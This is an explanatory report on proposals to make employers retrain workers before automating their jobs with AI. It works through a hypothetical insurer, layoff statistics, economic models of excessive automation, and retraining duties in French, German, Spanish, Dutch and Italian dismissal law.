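# Should firms have to retrain workers before automating their jobs with AI?

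## What would a duty to retrain before automating require?

A duty to retrain is a legal or contractual obligation on an employer to offer training before dismissing a worker whose job a machine or program has taken over. It is one of several kinds of rules about displacement, which is the loss of a job, or most of its hours, to a machine or program. Some of these rules only require a firm to warn workers, while others require it to consult them, train them or find them another job. Dismissal law in parts of Europe includes such duties, as do some union contracts. In the United States, federal law requires only a warning before large layoffs.

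Suppose an insurer with 600 employees wants an AI system to answer the calls and emails that 40 customer-service staff now handle. Suppose too that each of the 40 costs the firm $1,000 a week, so the team costs $40,000 a week, or a little over $2 million a year. In most of the United States, the insurer could switch the system on and dismiss all 40 the same day if they have no union. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN Act) requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs but no retraining. It generally applies only when at least 50 jobs are lost at one site, so it would not cover these 40.

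### From disclosure to a levy

Lawmakers who want more than this can choose from a range of duties, the weakest of which is disclosure. The insurer would have to tell its workers or a government office that AI is a reason for the cuts, but could then proceed as planned. Since 2025, New York has required employers that file a layoff notice to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. According to the National Law Review, they do so by ticking a box and then naming the technology.

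Advance notice rules require an employer to warn workers a fixed time before a layoff, after which it may dismiss them all. A 60-day notice period would cost the insurer at most about $340,000 in extra wages, and a 90-day period about $510,000. The actual cost is usually lower, because the staff keep answering calls during the notice period and a firm that plans ahead can give notice while it is still testing the system.

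Under a duty of consultation, the insurer must inform workers' representatives and hear their opinion before deciding, but it still makes the decision itself. The representatives may come from a union or, in much of Europe, from a works council, which a firm's employees elect and which has legal rights separate from any union's. A company operating in several EU countries may also have a European Works Council, which deals with cross-border matters.

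A right to be heard can help even when the firm makes the final decision, because workers may know things their managers do not. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying an AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to the union's members, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not share its call figures. The bank then reversed the cuts and, as Information Age reported, admitted an "error". The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave, according to Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The union's account is partisan, but the bank's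 admission supports its main point, that the jobs were still needed. However, the reversal took weeks of pressure and a tribunal case, which a right to be heard would not provide on its own.

A duty to bargain limits the firm's freedom to decide alone. In a weak version, the insurer must negotiate in good faith with the union but may go ahead if the talks fail. Codetermination is stronger because the system stays off until workers' representatives consent or an arbitrator settles the dispute. If the two sides bargain over the system itself, the workers might keep part of the work in human hands. If they bargain only over the consequences, the insurer could still close the call team, but it might have to compensate the workers under something like a German social plan, a restructuring agreement that an arbitration board can impose.

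So far, none of the 40 workers has been retrained. Under a duty to retrain, the insurer might have to offer each of them twelve weeks of training on full pay, with courses that cost $5,000 per worker. If all 40 accept, this would cost 40 × ($12,000 in wages + $5,000 in course fees) = $680,000, which equals 17 weeks of the wages that the system saves. The insurer would still be allowed to automate the work and to dismiss anyone who turns down the training, fails the course or finds no vacancy afterwards.

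Because of that last possibility, some rules also require redeployment, which means moving a worker to another job in the same firm or group instead of dismissing them. If the insurer has 15 suitable openings, it would have to offer them to the call staff before recruiting outside. Under most conceivable versions of the rule, it could then dismiss the other 25. A rule that forbade this would in effect ban layoffs for automation, which is a much heavier policy. Redeployment without training would probably help few of the 40, because openings for claims adjusters or fraud analysts require skills that phone work does not teach.

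A levy is an odd fit for the top of this ladder, because it costs money but otherwise leaves the firm freer than even a notice period does. The firm, or the maker of the technology, pays into a fund, and someone else does the training. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Because these taxes fall on the largest technology companies, the insurer would pay nothing directly and would owe its 40 staff nothing. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a House bill that would instead tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies meter use. If the supplier passed that tax on, the insurer would pay more as it gave the system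 more work.

### What the rules have to settle

After choosing how strong the duty should be, lawmakers would still have most of the hard drafting to do, including defining which technology it covers. If the duty applied only to "artificial intelligence", firms could dispute whether a phone menu with speech recognition counts. Extending it to all automation would also cover an insurer that buys better scheduling software. California's new disclosure law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes the broader approach, covering AI and other automated technology.

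Deciding which job losses count is harder. The insurer could dismiss the 40, but it could also stop replacing people who leave, and in a call centre with high turnover the team might shrink to ten in two years without any dismissals. It could also cut everyone's hours. If the 40 work for an outsourcing company, the insurer can end the contract without dismissing anyone, and the outsourcing company can truthfully attribute any dismissals to losing a client. The Minnesota Senate bill *S.F. No. 4576* (2026) would address one of these gaps by also counting a cut of 10 percent or more in a unit's working time within 12 months. For the insurer's team, a 10 percent cut is the equivalent of four full-time jobs.

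A duty to retrain would also have to define when automation has caused a job loss. The Minnesota text covers losses that AI or other automated technology causes "in whole or in substantial part", so someone has to decide what counts as substantial. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, told IT Brew (2026) that technology companies now blame AI for two kinds of cut. In one, the system does the work of the people who leave, and in the other, the company drops a line of business to put the money into AI. If the insurer closed its marketing department to pay for the new call system, no program would be doing the marketers' work, so under a strict definition they would not be displaced. A duty that applied to every redundancy would avoid this question, but it would also cover many layoffs unrelated to automation.

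A size threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but the higher it is, the more workers the law misses. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, from a law firm that represents employers, notes that the state left its coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged. A layoff too small to require notice before the amendment therefore requires no disclosure after it. Thresholds can count the firm's total staff or the number of people it dismisses, and the choice matters here because the insurer is a large firm making a small layoff.

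Different parties can pay for different parts of retraining. An insurer might pay wages during the training while the state pays for the courses, or a fund might reimburse both. The public can also pay the whole cost. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US federal programme that paid for training and income support for workers who lost jobs to imports, did not charge the importing firms. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) notes that many of the bills in Congress on AI and jobs also aim to create training programmes. Public money could instead fund wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job and does not require the worker to take a course.

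The length of the training limits what it can teach. An early draft of the Minnesota bill, on the Minnesota Legislature's website, would give each affected worker 90 days of transitional employment starting on the date of the notice, so the warning and the help overlap. Three months is enough to learn the insurer's claims software but far too short to qualify as a nurse. The drafters also have to say whether the training must lead to a job inside the firm or may prepare people to leave it. The insurer benefits when an employee learns to process claims, but it gets nothing when one retrains as an electrician, so it will resist paying for that.

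A duty to retrain could require a firm to make an effort or to achieve a result. Under a duty of effort, the insurer complies once it offers a suitable course in good faith, even if none of the 40 workers finds a job afterwards. Under a duty of result, it complies only when each of them has a new job, and it bears the risk that a trainee fails or that no job exists. A duty of effort is far easier to meet but also easier to fake, since a subscription to a library of training videos formally counts as an offer of training. Courts or arbitrators then have to judge whether the offer was serious. A duty of result is simple to check, but it could make firms wary of hiring people whose work they may later want to automate.

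Finally, the law needs a penalty or remedy for breach, and the choice affects whether firms comply. In the example, if the state fines the insurer $5,000 for each worker it fails to train, the insurer can pay $200,000 and save $480,000 by ignoring the duty. If a court can declare the dismissals void, the insurer may have to take 40 people back at $40,000 a week, with back pay, and skipping the training is no longer worth the risk. A court could also order the firm to stop using the system until it complies. Employers have most reason to fear this remedy, which would bring a duty to retrain close to a power to veto automation.

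### How many jobs employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of US layoff announcements, sorted by the reason the employer gives. Through the end of November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21 percent of all the cuts they announced, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). At the same point in 2025, the number was 54,694.

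The percentage jumped partly because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Last year's 54,694 AI cuts were about 5 percent of that year's total, and the same number would be about 8 percent of this year's. The count of AI cuts also varies widely from month to month. According to figures from CME Group (2026), employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May alone, more than a quarter of the eleven-month total. Andy Challenger described the three months before November as quiet. Because the count varies this much, it probably depends on a small number of large companies.

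It also counts announced cuts, some of which will not happen for years. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods maker, said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Andy Challenger told Newsweek that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, cited AI in November. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record, so the invented case above is plausible.

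The larger difficulty is that the count relies on the reasons employers give in their announcements and does not independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautioned. Employers may overstate AI's part, because a company that overhired or lost customers looks better if it presents its layoffs as modernisation. Critics call this "AI-washing". *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in February that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found little trace of AI in labour-market data. In October Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, likewise told Human Resources Director that the firm's data showed no mass replacement of workers.

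An employer may also hide AI's part in layoffs. In Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), Andy Challenger said businesses had been reluctant to blame AI because they feared a public backlash, but that this might be changing as executives try to justify their AI spending to shareholders. Employers' willingness to cite AI seems to depend on the audience. No employer ticked New York's checkbox in its first year, while companies across the country were citing AI in their public announcements. New York has so many banks, insurers and media companies that it is hard to believe none of its large layoffs involved automation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributed the unticked boxes to a lack of clear guidance.

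The 142,393 figure is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs AI has taken, and it could be too high or too low. It is a decent measure of how often employers choose to name AI. A duty to retrain would also change the figure, because employers can now name AI for free but would then have to pay for retraining if they did.

### What each side claims

Supporters say a firm that profits from replacing workers owes them something. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements to this effect from the Teamsters union, a teachers' union and the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, though the bill they endorse would impose a levy, not a duty to retrain. The economic argument is based on externalities, the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the decision-maker. The insurer keeps the $2 million a year, while the 40 workers, their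 families and the unemployment system bear the loss. Supporters add that the employer knows first which jobs will go and is best placed to prepare people for the ones that remain.

Opponents answer that the duty would slow down a technology that makes firms more productive, and that money would go to training that often doesn't lead to work. They also fear hold-up, in which one side claims part of the return on an investment already made by using its power to block or delay it. Niloy Ray, a lawyer at Littler who advises employers on AI, told Bloomberg Government that bans on automating certain work don't account for how often new technology has created jobs. He said the car put New York's horse-drawn carriage drivers out of business but created jobs for taxi drivers. He would rather governments offer incentives to teach people to use AI than penalize employers who adopt it.

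## Do firms automate too fast and retrain too little?

Neither the insurer's savings nor the loss to its 40 workers proves whether it was right to automate when it did. If the $2 million a year goes into lower premiums or into work that people value more, the gains may exceed the losses, and a government could tax the winners to help the losers without telling any firm when to automate. To justify a rule that interferes with the firm's decision, economists look for a market failure, a reason that firms acting in their own interest automate more, or train less, than is best for everyone taken together.

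Four such reasons have a worked-out theory behind them. The oldest concerns who pays for skills. The other three concern the pace of automation: one starts from workers who cannot borrow, another from a shortage of retraining places, and the third from laid-off workers who stop buying what firms sell. All three come from mathematical models, so they show what would follow from certain assumptions about automation and do not measure what AI has done so far.

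### Skills that a rival can hire away

In 1964 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to other employers, from specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. A call worker whom the insurer teaches to use its in-house claims software gains a specific skill, while one who earns a bookkeeping certificate gains general skills.

Becker argued that competition for workers keeps firms from paying for training in general skills. Suppose a course would raise what a worker produces by $10,000 a year at any insurer. Rivals would then offer her up to $10,000 more, and her employer would have to match them to keep her. Since the whole gain goes into her wage, the employer earns nothing from the course and will not pay for it. The worker has good reason to pay for it herself, either directly or by accepting a lower wage while she trains. On this reasoning,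 there is a shortage of training only if workers cannot raise the money, and the remedy is then better loans. Rivals will not bid for specific skills, which are useful only at her current employer, so the employer can recover its training costs and will share those costs with her.

*Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), a survey of later theories, showed that firms often pay for general training anyway. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful at other firms. In 1991 the average apprentice cost a German firm about 17,900 marks a year more than the apprentice's work was worth. Under much more cautious assumptions, the average firm made a net gain, but firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,500 marks per apprentice. In the United States, temporary-help agencies taught computer and typing skills at their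 own expense to people who had no obligation to stay.

Firms can gain from training a worker because her wage usually rises by less than her output, a pattern Acemoglu and Pischke call a compressed wage structure. Changing jobs takes time and money, and other employers cannot easily see what she has learned or how able she is, so they do not offer her the full value of her extra output. Suppose a course raises her output by $10,000 a year and her wage by $6,000. The firm keeps the other $4,000 each year, so if it expects her to stay for three years, it will spend up to $12,000 on the course. If the gap between her output and her wage were the same before and after the course, the firm would gain nothing by training her.

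Firms therefore train more than Becker predicted but probably still too little. In the example, the firm weighs the cost of training against its own gain of $4,000 a year and ignores the worker's $6,000. It also ignores the profit her later employers will make from her skills. The firm will not provide a course that costs $20,000 and returns $30,000 over three years unless she pays part of the price. That is risky for her, because the firm can promise training, pay her a low wage in exchange, and then use her for ordinary work. Courts would struggle to tell whether the firm had kept its promise, because so much workplace training consists of advice and practice.

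Some of the evidence for this account is weak. Employers in two American surveys reported productivity gains from training about ten times as large as the wage gains, but the productivity scores were subjective. The account is also about workers the firm hopes to keep. An insurer that plans to dismiss its call staff has even less reason to train them, because it would get none of the return on that training.

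### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can also come too fast because workers lose income before its benefits arrive. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model this mismatch in *Inefficient Automation*. In their model, when firms automate an occupation, its wages fall and its workers gradually move to other occupations. Moving can involve months of unemployment or retraining, and workers are less productive in the new occupation because some of their old skills don't apply. Their income drops sharply and then partly recovers.

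Displaced workers who expect a better income in a few years would like to borrow against it. Most cannot, so they cut their spending, and a dollar in the first year is worth far more to them than a dollar in the fifth. The firm discounts future returns at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people with savings, so it will accept low returns early for high returns later. The workers would give up some of the later gains for a higher income now, but no market lets them make that trade with the firm.

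In the simplest version of their model, Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can tax automation and slow the movement of workers into other occupations in a way that makes displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. This holds even if the government does not care about inequality.

They then fitted a richer version to American wages since 1980. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without any policy and 22 years under the best tax. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 percent over a decade and then fades to zero. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, but in this version other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is small, at 0.20 percent, and the estimate is fragile, since Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had put it at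 4 percent in the working paper of the same title.

They point out a further problem for AI. Robots and automated checkouts tend to displace people on low or middle incomes with little savings, while AI that handles language tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily. The insurer's call staff, on $52,000 a year, probably fall in between. The argument also justifies only a delay. Once the workers have moved, their incomes are steady, they have no reason to borrow, and the firms' decisions are efficient again.

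Cash for displaced workers would fix the underlying problem, but helping them as much as the tax does would cost the government about $19,000 per affected worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. By the same accounting, Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget would be worth $27.6 billion.

### The queue for retraining

Even if every worker could borrow freely, a wave of layoffs might overwhelm the teachers, course places and job counsellors who help people into new work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, published in November, holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how fast it arrives. The number of displaced workers who get back into work each year is

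M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the queue, meaning displaced workers still retraining or looking for work. Z is the most people the system can return to work in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would return to work if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati estimates from federal training records that ρ is about 1.26 a year, which means people would take an average of nine and a half months to return to work.

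In a region where Z is 1,000, if 100 people are in the queue, they return to work at a rate of 118 a year, and each can expect to be back at work in about ten months. With 1,000 people in the queue, the rate is 716 a year and the average time is seventeen months. With 3,000, the rate is 977 a year and the average time is three years. The system is then almost at its limit, and each new arrival mostly makes the others wait longer.

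In the model, some people give up waiting and leave the labour force for good, typically for disability benefits or early retirement. Those who do get through enter the jobs they retrained for at around the same time, which lowers wages there and makes the wait look less worthwhile to everyone behind them.

Levy Yeyati compares slow adoption, which takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, with fast adoption, which takes 4.4 years. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force is 8 percent when adoption is slow and 26 percent when it is fast.

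Fast adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so it may still be worthwhile. In Levy Yeyati's model, it gives a net gain in market output only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 12.0 percent. The threshold falls to 7.2 percent if the time people spend outside the labour force is also given a value, which he sets at 58 percent of the earnings they give up. He compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on OECD estimates, in which productivity rises by 4.1 and 9.4 percent. The higher gain meets the 7.2 percent threshold but not the 12.0 percent one, and the lower gain meets neither. Whether fast adoption is a mistake in the model therefore depends on how productive AI turns out to be and how ready the retraining system is.

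As the system's capacity shrinks, the bar first rises and then falls. If the system could handle twice as many people, the bar would drop from 7.2 percent to 3.4 percent, and if it could handle half as many, the bar would rise to 9.0 percent. But at a sixth of the original capacity the bar is 7.6 percent, because so many workers give up even on the slow path that automating fast does less additional harm. A lower bar can therefore mean either that the system copes well or that it barely works.

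In the model, displaced workers also harm one another by lengthening the queue. One extra displacement at the peak of the slow path costs the displaced worker the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs the other people in the queue 1.29 years. If it happens five years later, the cost to others is only 0.46 years.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because nobody has measured Z. The main federal programme trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year, but that is only one route back to work, and the paper's results cover capacities from 0.44 to 5.25 percent of the workforce a year. Levy Yeyati also assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of labour tasks. At 25 percent, the 7.2 percent threshold drops to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent it rises to 9.9 percent. Another assumption is that each worker's worth of automated tasks puts one worker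 in the queue. Firms that shrink through retirements or move people to other jobs in-house would send far fewer.

### Customers without wages

The fourth reason is that displaced workers spend less, which reduces firms' own sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms therefore automate so much that even their owners end up worse off.

Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product. A worker does a task for a wage w, and AI does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα, where k measures how difficult integration is. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage, through a new job or benefits, and spends a share λ of any income on the industry's product. Each automated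 task therefore takes away

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The firms split the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers its own costs, which happens when s − ℓ/N = kα. The share it automates is

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms made the decision together, they would count the whole of ℓ and would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between the two is

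ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist has no gap, because it bears the entire loss itself. As the number of competitors grows, the gap widens towards ℓ/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. With the wage set at 1, the saving s is 0.70 and the lost spending ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If there are many firms and k is 1, they automate 70 percent of tasks, although 35 percent would be best for them jointly. The table shows what happens if retraining raises the share of pay workers recover. The last column gives the profit firms lose by automating too much, as a share of their original wage bill.

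| Pay recovered (η) | Sales lost per task (ℓ) | Tasks firms automate | Best for firms jointly | Gap | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.35 | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 6.1% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 70% | 70% | none | none |

Better retraining does not make the firms automate less. Each one is too small a part of the market to notice the lost sales, so it automates 70 percent of tasks whatever the recovered share η is. The gap shrinks because more of the automation is harmless when displaced workers find decent jobs. Doubling the recovered share from 30 to 60 percent closes less than half of the gap but eliminates two-thirds of the lost profit, because the last few tasks automated do the most damage.

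The paper's abstract is less favorable to retraining than this, listing "upskilling" among the policies that cannot eliminate the excess. That claim is correct as long as displaced workers earn less than before, and it rests on evidence from past layoffs, after which workers suffered large and lasting losses. If retraining fully restored their old pay, the excess would disappear, and if they went on to earn more than before, firms would automate too little. Whether upskilling can eliminate the excess therefore depends on how well retraining works in practice, which a later section covers.

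Bargaining does not close the gap in the model either. Severance pay narrows it by making automation less profitable and giving workers more to spend. But most of the lost sales hit rival firms, whose owners take no part in the bargaining. The firms could instead agree to automate less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, since automating is profitable whatever the others do. If only M of the N firms kept to it, a gap of ℓ(1 − M/N)/k would remain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can close the gap. In the example, the tax would be 0.35, or half of what the firm saves.

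The paper's assumptions are open to some doubt. It first assumes fixed wages, but its result still holds when wages can fall. Lower wages make automation less attractive, so fewer markets have the problem, but where firms still automate, they automate too much. The basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product matters more. Letting them spend some narrows the gap without closing it. In a whole economy, though, profits that owners don't spend often finance investment, and building data centres creates jobs and sales. The model also has no central bank, which could cut interest rates when spending falls.

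The numbers in the example are also illustrations. Nobody has estimated k for AI, so the model cannot predict what share of tasks firms will automate. According to the paper, the sign of excessive automation would be profits falling while layoffs rise, and displacement had not reached the necessary scale by March, when the paper was written. By the end of November, American employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, fewer than one for every thousand workers in the country. Even if the true number were several times higher, the lost spending would be hard to detect.

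### Has new work always turned up?

The usual reply is that machines have been displacing people for two centuries and most people still have jobs. New technology creates new tasks, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that new tasks have largely made up for past displacement. But they also cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that over the past four decades displacement has intensified and new work has not always kept pace.

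This history most weakens the argument about lost demand, because workers who move into good new jobs keep spending. It weakens the arguments about borrowing and queues less, because in both of those models new work exists from the start and the harm comes from how long people take to reach it. Displaced workers can have a bad decade even if recovery follows in the long run.

Another objection is that workers can lose out even when no market has failed. In a model by Asriyan and colleagues (2026), firms automate junior work, and people then earn less when they start out and more later. Fewer people therefore choose careers that depend on experience, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. Workers can end up worse off, yet the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain from a change unless somebody else loses. Workers who are already experienced, for example, get the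 higher senior wages without having had the lower junior ones. If AI works like this, a policy to protect workers would have to be justified by fairness rather than efficiency.

### Which arguments support a duty on employers?

A duty to retrain would address some of these failures much better than others. Underinvestment in skills is the most natural reason for one, but a duty shares a problem that Acemoglu and Pischke describe for subsidies. If nobody can check the quality of the training, a subsidized firm will take the money and train no more than before. A firm under a duty could likewise comply by providing training of little value. Germany deals with this through outside exams and works councils that monitor the training.

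Even under a well-enforced duty to retrain, the firm would still prefer courses that are useful only in-house, which suit the workers it will redeploy. Public funding of general courses fits the theory better for the 25 call workers who have no vacancy to move into.

The borrowing problem calls for giving displaced workers money early, and the training itself matters little to solving it. Beraja and Zorzi mention that a government could require firms that automate to pay severance instead of the tax. Twelve weeks of training on full pay would give a displaced worker $12,000 when she needs it most, but twelve weeks of severance would give her the same amount and leave her free to look for a job. The borrowing problem is therefore a reason to make employers pay something, but not a reason to require training in particular.

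Congestion is the weakest reason for a duty to retrain, though it is the strongest for public spending. If a law made the insurer pay the full 1.22 years of earnings that an extra displacement costs the worker herself, the insurer would still ignore the 1.29 years that it costs the other people in the queue. Levy Yeyati shows that a firm in this position can still automate too early. A duty could even make matters worse if the insurer sent its 40 workers to the local college and they took places that other people needed. Training them with its own staff would help by adding places, and redeploying them would keep them out of the queue altogether. Otherwise the remedy is to build more training capacity quickly. If capacity grew by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption would fall modestly, from 7.2 to 6.5 percent.

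Lost demand is an argument for a tax on automation, but in this model a duty to retrain works partly like one. Any cost that a firm pays for each worker it displaces makes it automate less, whoever receives the money, and a larger cost has a larger effect. The insurer's retraining bill was $17,000 per worker. If the AI system replaces each worker for five years, it saves $260,000 in wages per job, so the duty would cost about 6.5 percent of the wage, compared with 35 percent for the tax in the example. In the model, the duty would reduce automation from 70 to about 63 percent of tasks, still far above the 35 percent that would be best for the firms jointly. To match the tax, the insurer would have to pay about $91,000 for each worker it displaced.

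## Where does European dismissal law already require retraining?

In several European countries, an employer who dismisses a worker for business reasons may have to show that there was no reasonable alternative, and retraining can count as one. These rules apply whatever the reason for cutting the job, including automation.

Suppose a bookkeeper has worked for ten years at a firm with 200 employees and earns €30,000 a year. After buying an AI system that reads invoices and enters them in the accounts, the firm no longer needs her. But it has a vacancy in credit control, the team that chases unpaid bills, which she could fill after eight weeks of training. Her wages for those eight weeks would come to about €4,600, before course fees.

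### The bookkeeper in France, Germany and Spain

French law accepts automation as a reason for dismissing a worker. Under Article L1233-3 of the Labour Code, a dismissal is economic if it results from the abolition or transformation of a job for reasons unrelated to the worker personally (French Business Law, *Article L1233-3*). The article lists technological change separately from financial difficulties, so a profitable firm can rely on it too.

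Article L1233-4 then lets the firm dismiss her only after it has made "all efforts to train and adapt" and if it cannot move her to an available job in the firm or its group in France, according to the translation in French Business Law's *Article L1233-4 of the French Labour Code*. The new job should be in the same category, or an equivalent one with equivalent pay, and the firm can offer her a lower one only if she expressly agrees. She may refuse an offer, but the firm must keep looking for other jobs until it notifies her of the dismissal, according to the government guide *Dismissal for economic reasons* from Service-Public.

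Before dismissing a worker for economic reasons, a French employer must offer her a vacant post even if she needs additional training to fill it, and must provide that training, as Michelet (2022) explains in *Licenciement économique*. Courts don't require the employer to provide a new basic qualification, so a firm with a vacancy in credit control owes her a course in credit control but not a law degree. If she sues, the firm has to show that it looked for other posts. If it can't, the court can award her between three and ten months' pay on top of her severance, or €7,500 to €25,000 if she earned €2,500 a month. The court can also propose reinstatement, but either side may refuse.

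French employers with at least 1,000 employees must also offer and pay for redeployment leave, which includes training and help with finding work, according to French Business Law's *Article L1233-71*. This training can prepare someone for a job at another firm.

German courts reject an employer's decision to automate only if it is arbitrary, but they look much more closely at what happens to the worker. Section 1(2) of the Dismissal Protection Act, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, makes a dismissal unjustified if the worker could stay on after reasonable retraining and has agreed to retrain. The Act generally covers workplaces with more than ten employees, with part-timers counted as fractions. Someone who works up to 20 hours a week counts as half, according to IHK Ostwestfalen's *Kündigungsgründe und Kündigungsschutz*, a chamber of commerce leaflet.

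A German employer does not have to train someone for a job that doesn't exist. The Federal Labour Court held in 1991 that a suitable post must be free when the employer gives notice, or be foreseeable with sufficient certainty by the end of the training. The court left open how the length and cost of a course affect whether it is reasonable, according to the summary in Haufe's *Personenbedingte Kündigung*. The bookkeeper has a strong case if there is a vacancy in credit control and the course takes eight weeks, but she has no right to training under this rule if no vacancy exists or is expected.

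The firm must prove the facts that make the dismissal necessary. In practice, the bookkeeper first says what other work she could do, and the firm then has to show why that is impossible. If she sues within three weeks and wins, her employment continues and the firm usually owes her back pay. Many workers settle for money instead, and the firm's risk of having to take them back raises the amount they receive.

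Spanish law treats a bookkeeper differently depending on how much of her job an AI system takes over. If she is still the bookkeeper but now has to supervise the AI's entries, Article 52(b) of the Workers' Statute applies, which covers dismissal for failing to adapt to technical changes in the job. The firm must first offer her a course in paid working time. It must then wait at least two months after the change or the end of the course before dismissing her.

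Fernández Ramírez (2026), in *Reevaluación del despido por falta de adaptación a las nuevas tecnologías*, stresses that two months is only a minimum. The reasonable period depends on the complexity of the change, the quality of the training and the worker's experience. The employer must prove that it gave the worker the means and time to adapt, so it needs records of the training and the worker's progress.

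If the system takes over the whole job, the firm can instead abolish the post on technical grounds under Article 52(c), which does not require a course. The firm then pays her 20 days' wages per year of service, about €16,400. If a court finds the dismissal unjustified, the rate rises to 33 days, about €27,100, and the firm can usually choose between paying that and taking her back. Losing in court therefore costs the firm about €10,700 more than winning, apart from legal fees.

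Oddly, a Spanish employer that automates part of a job has to train the worker before dismissing her for failing to adapt, but one that automates the whole job does not. Employers may therefore have a reason to describe a changed job as an abolished one, to avoid this duty. Fernández Ramírez warns that an employer could also do the reverse, in effect replacing the old job with one that needs different qualifications, calling this a modification, and dismissing the worker for failing to adapt.

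### The Netherlands and Italy

The Dutch rule comes closest to an explicit duty to retrain. Article 7:669 of the Civil Code allows a dismissal only if the employer has a reasonable ground and cannot move the worker to another suitable post within a reasonable period, even with training. Abolishing a job to run the business more efficiently can be a reasonable ground. For most workers, the reasonable period is as long as the statutory notice period, which is three months for someone with ten years' service. An eight-week course would fit within those three months, but a one-year course would not.

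In the Netherlands, too, an employer normally needs permission before dismissing a worker on business grounds. The employer applies to the UWV, the public employment insurance agency, and has to explain why redeployment is impossible. A worker who thinks the agency was wrong to give permission can ask a court to restore her employment.

Italian judges derived a duty to redeploy workers, known as *repêchage*, from a 1966 law that requires a justified reason for dismissal. The employer must show that the reorganization is genuine, that it caused the dismissal and that no other post was available. Since 2016 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, has put the whole burden of proving the last point on the employer. The employer can do this by showing that all posts were filled and that it hired nobody for a reasonable time afterwards.

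In Italy, a worker hired since March 2015 can get her job back if the employer's stated reason for dismissing her did not exist, but she gets only compensation if the employer merely failed in its duty to look for another post for her. *Licenziamento per giustificato motivo oggettivo e obbligo di repêchage* (Simoncini, 2025) traces this distinction to two Constitutional Court rulings of 2024.

### Workers replaced by software

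In March 2019 a hotel company in the Canary Islands dismissed an accounts officer whose job was much like the bookkeeper's. The company had bought software that matched payments to invoices and chased unpaid bills. The software cost €12,900 a year, compared with €28,412 for her wages and social security contributions, and it also ran at night and at weekends.

The dismissed worker won her case. The company said the software had taken over 70 percent of two of her tasks, but the Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas (2019) noted that the software was handling only 7 of some 500 clients when she was dismissed. They were the biggest clients, but the company produced no data on how much of her time they took. Its figures for the time saved came from a consultancy's slides. The judge ordered the company to take her back or pay her €28,305, less the severance it had already paid.

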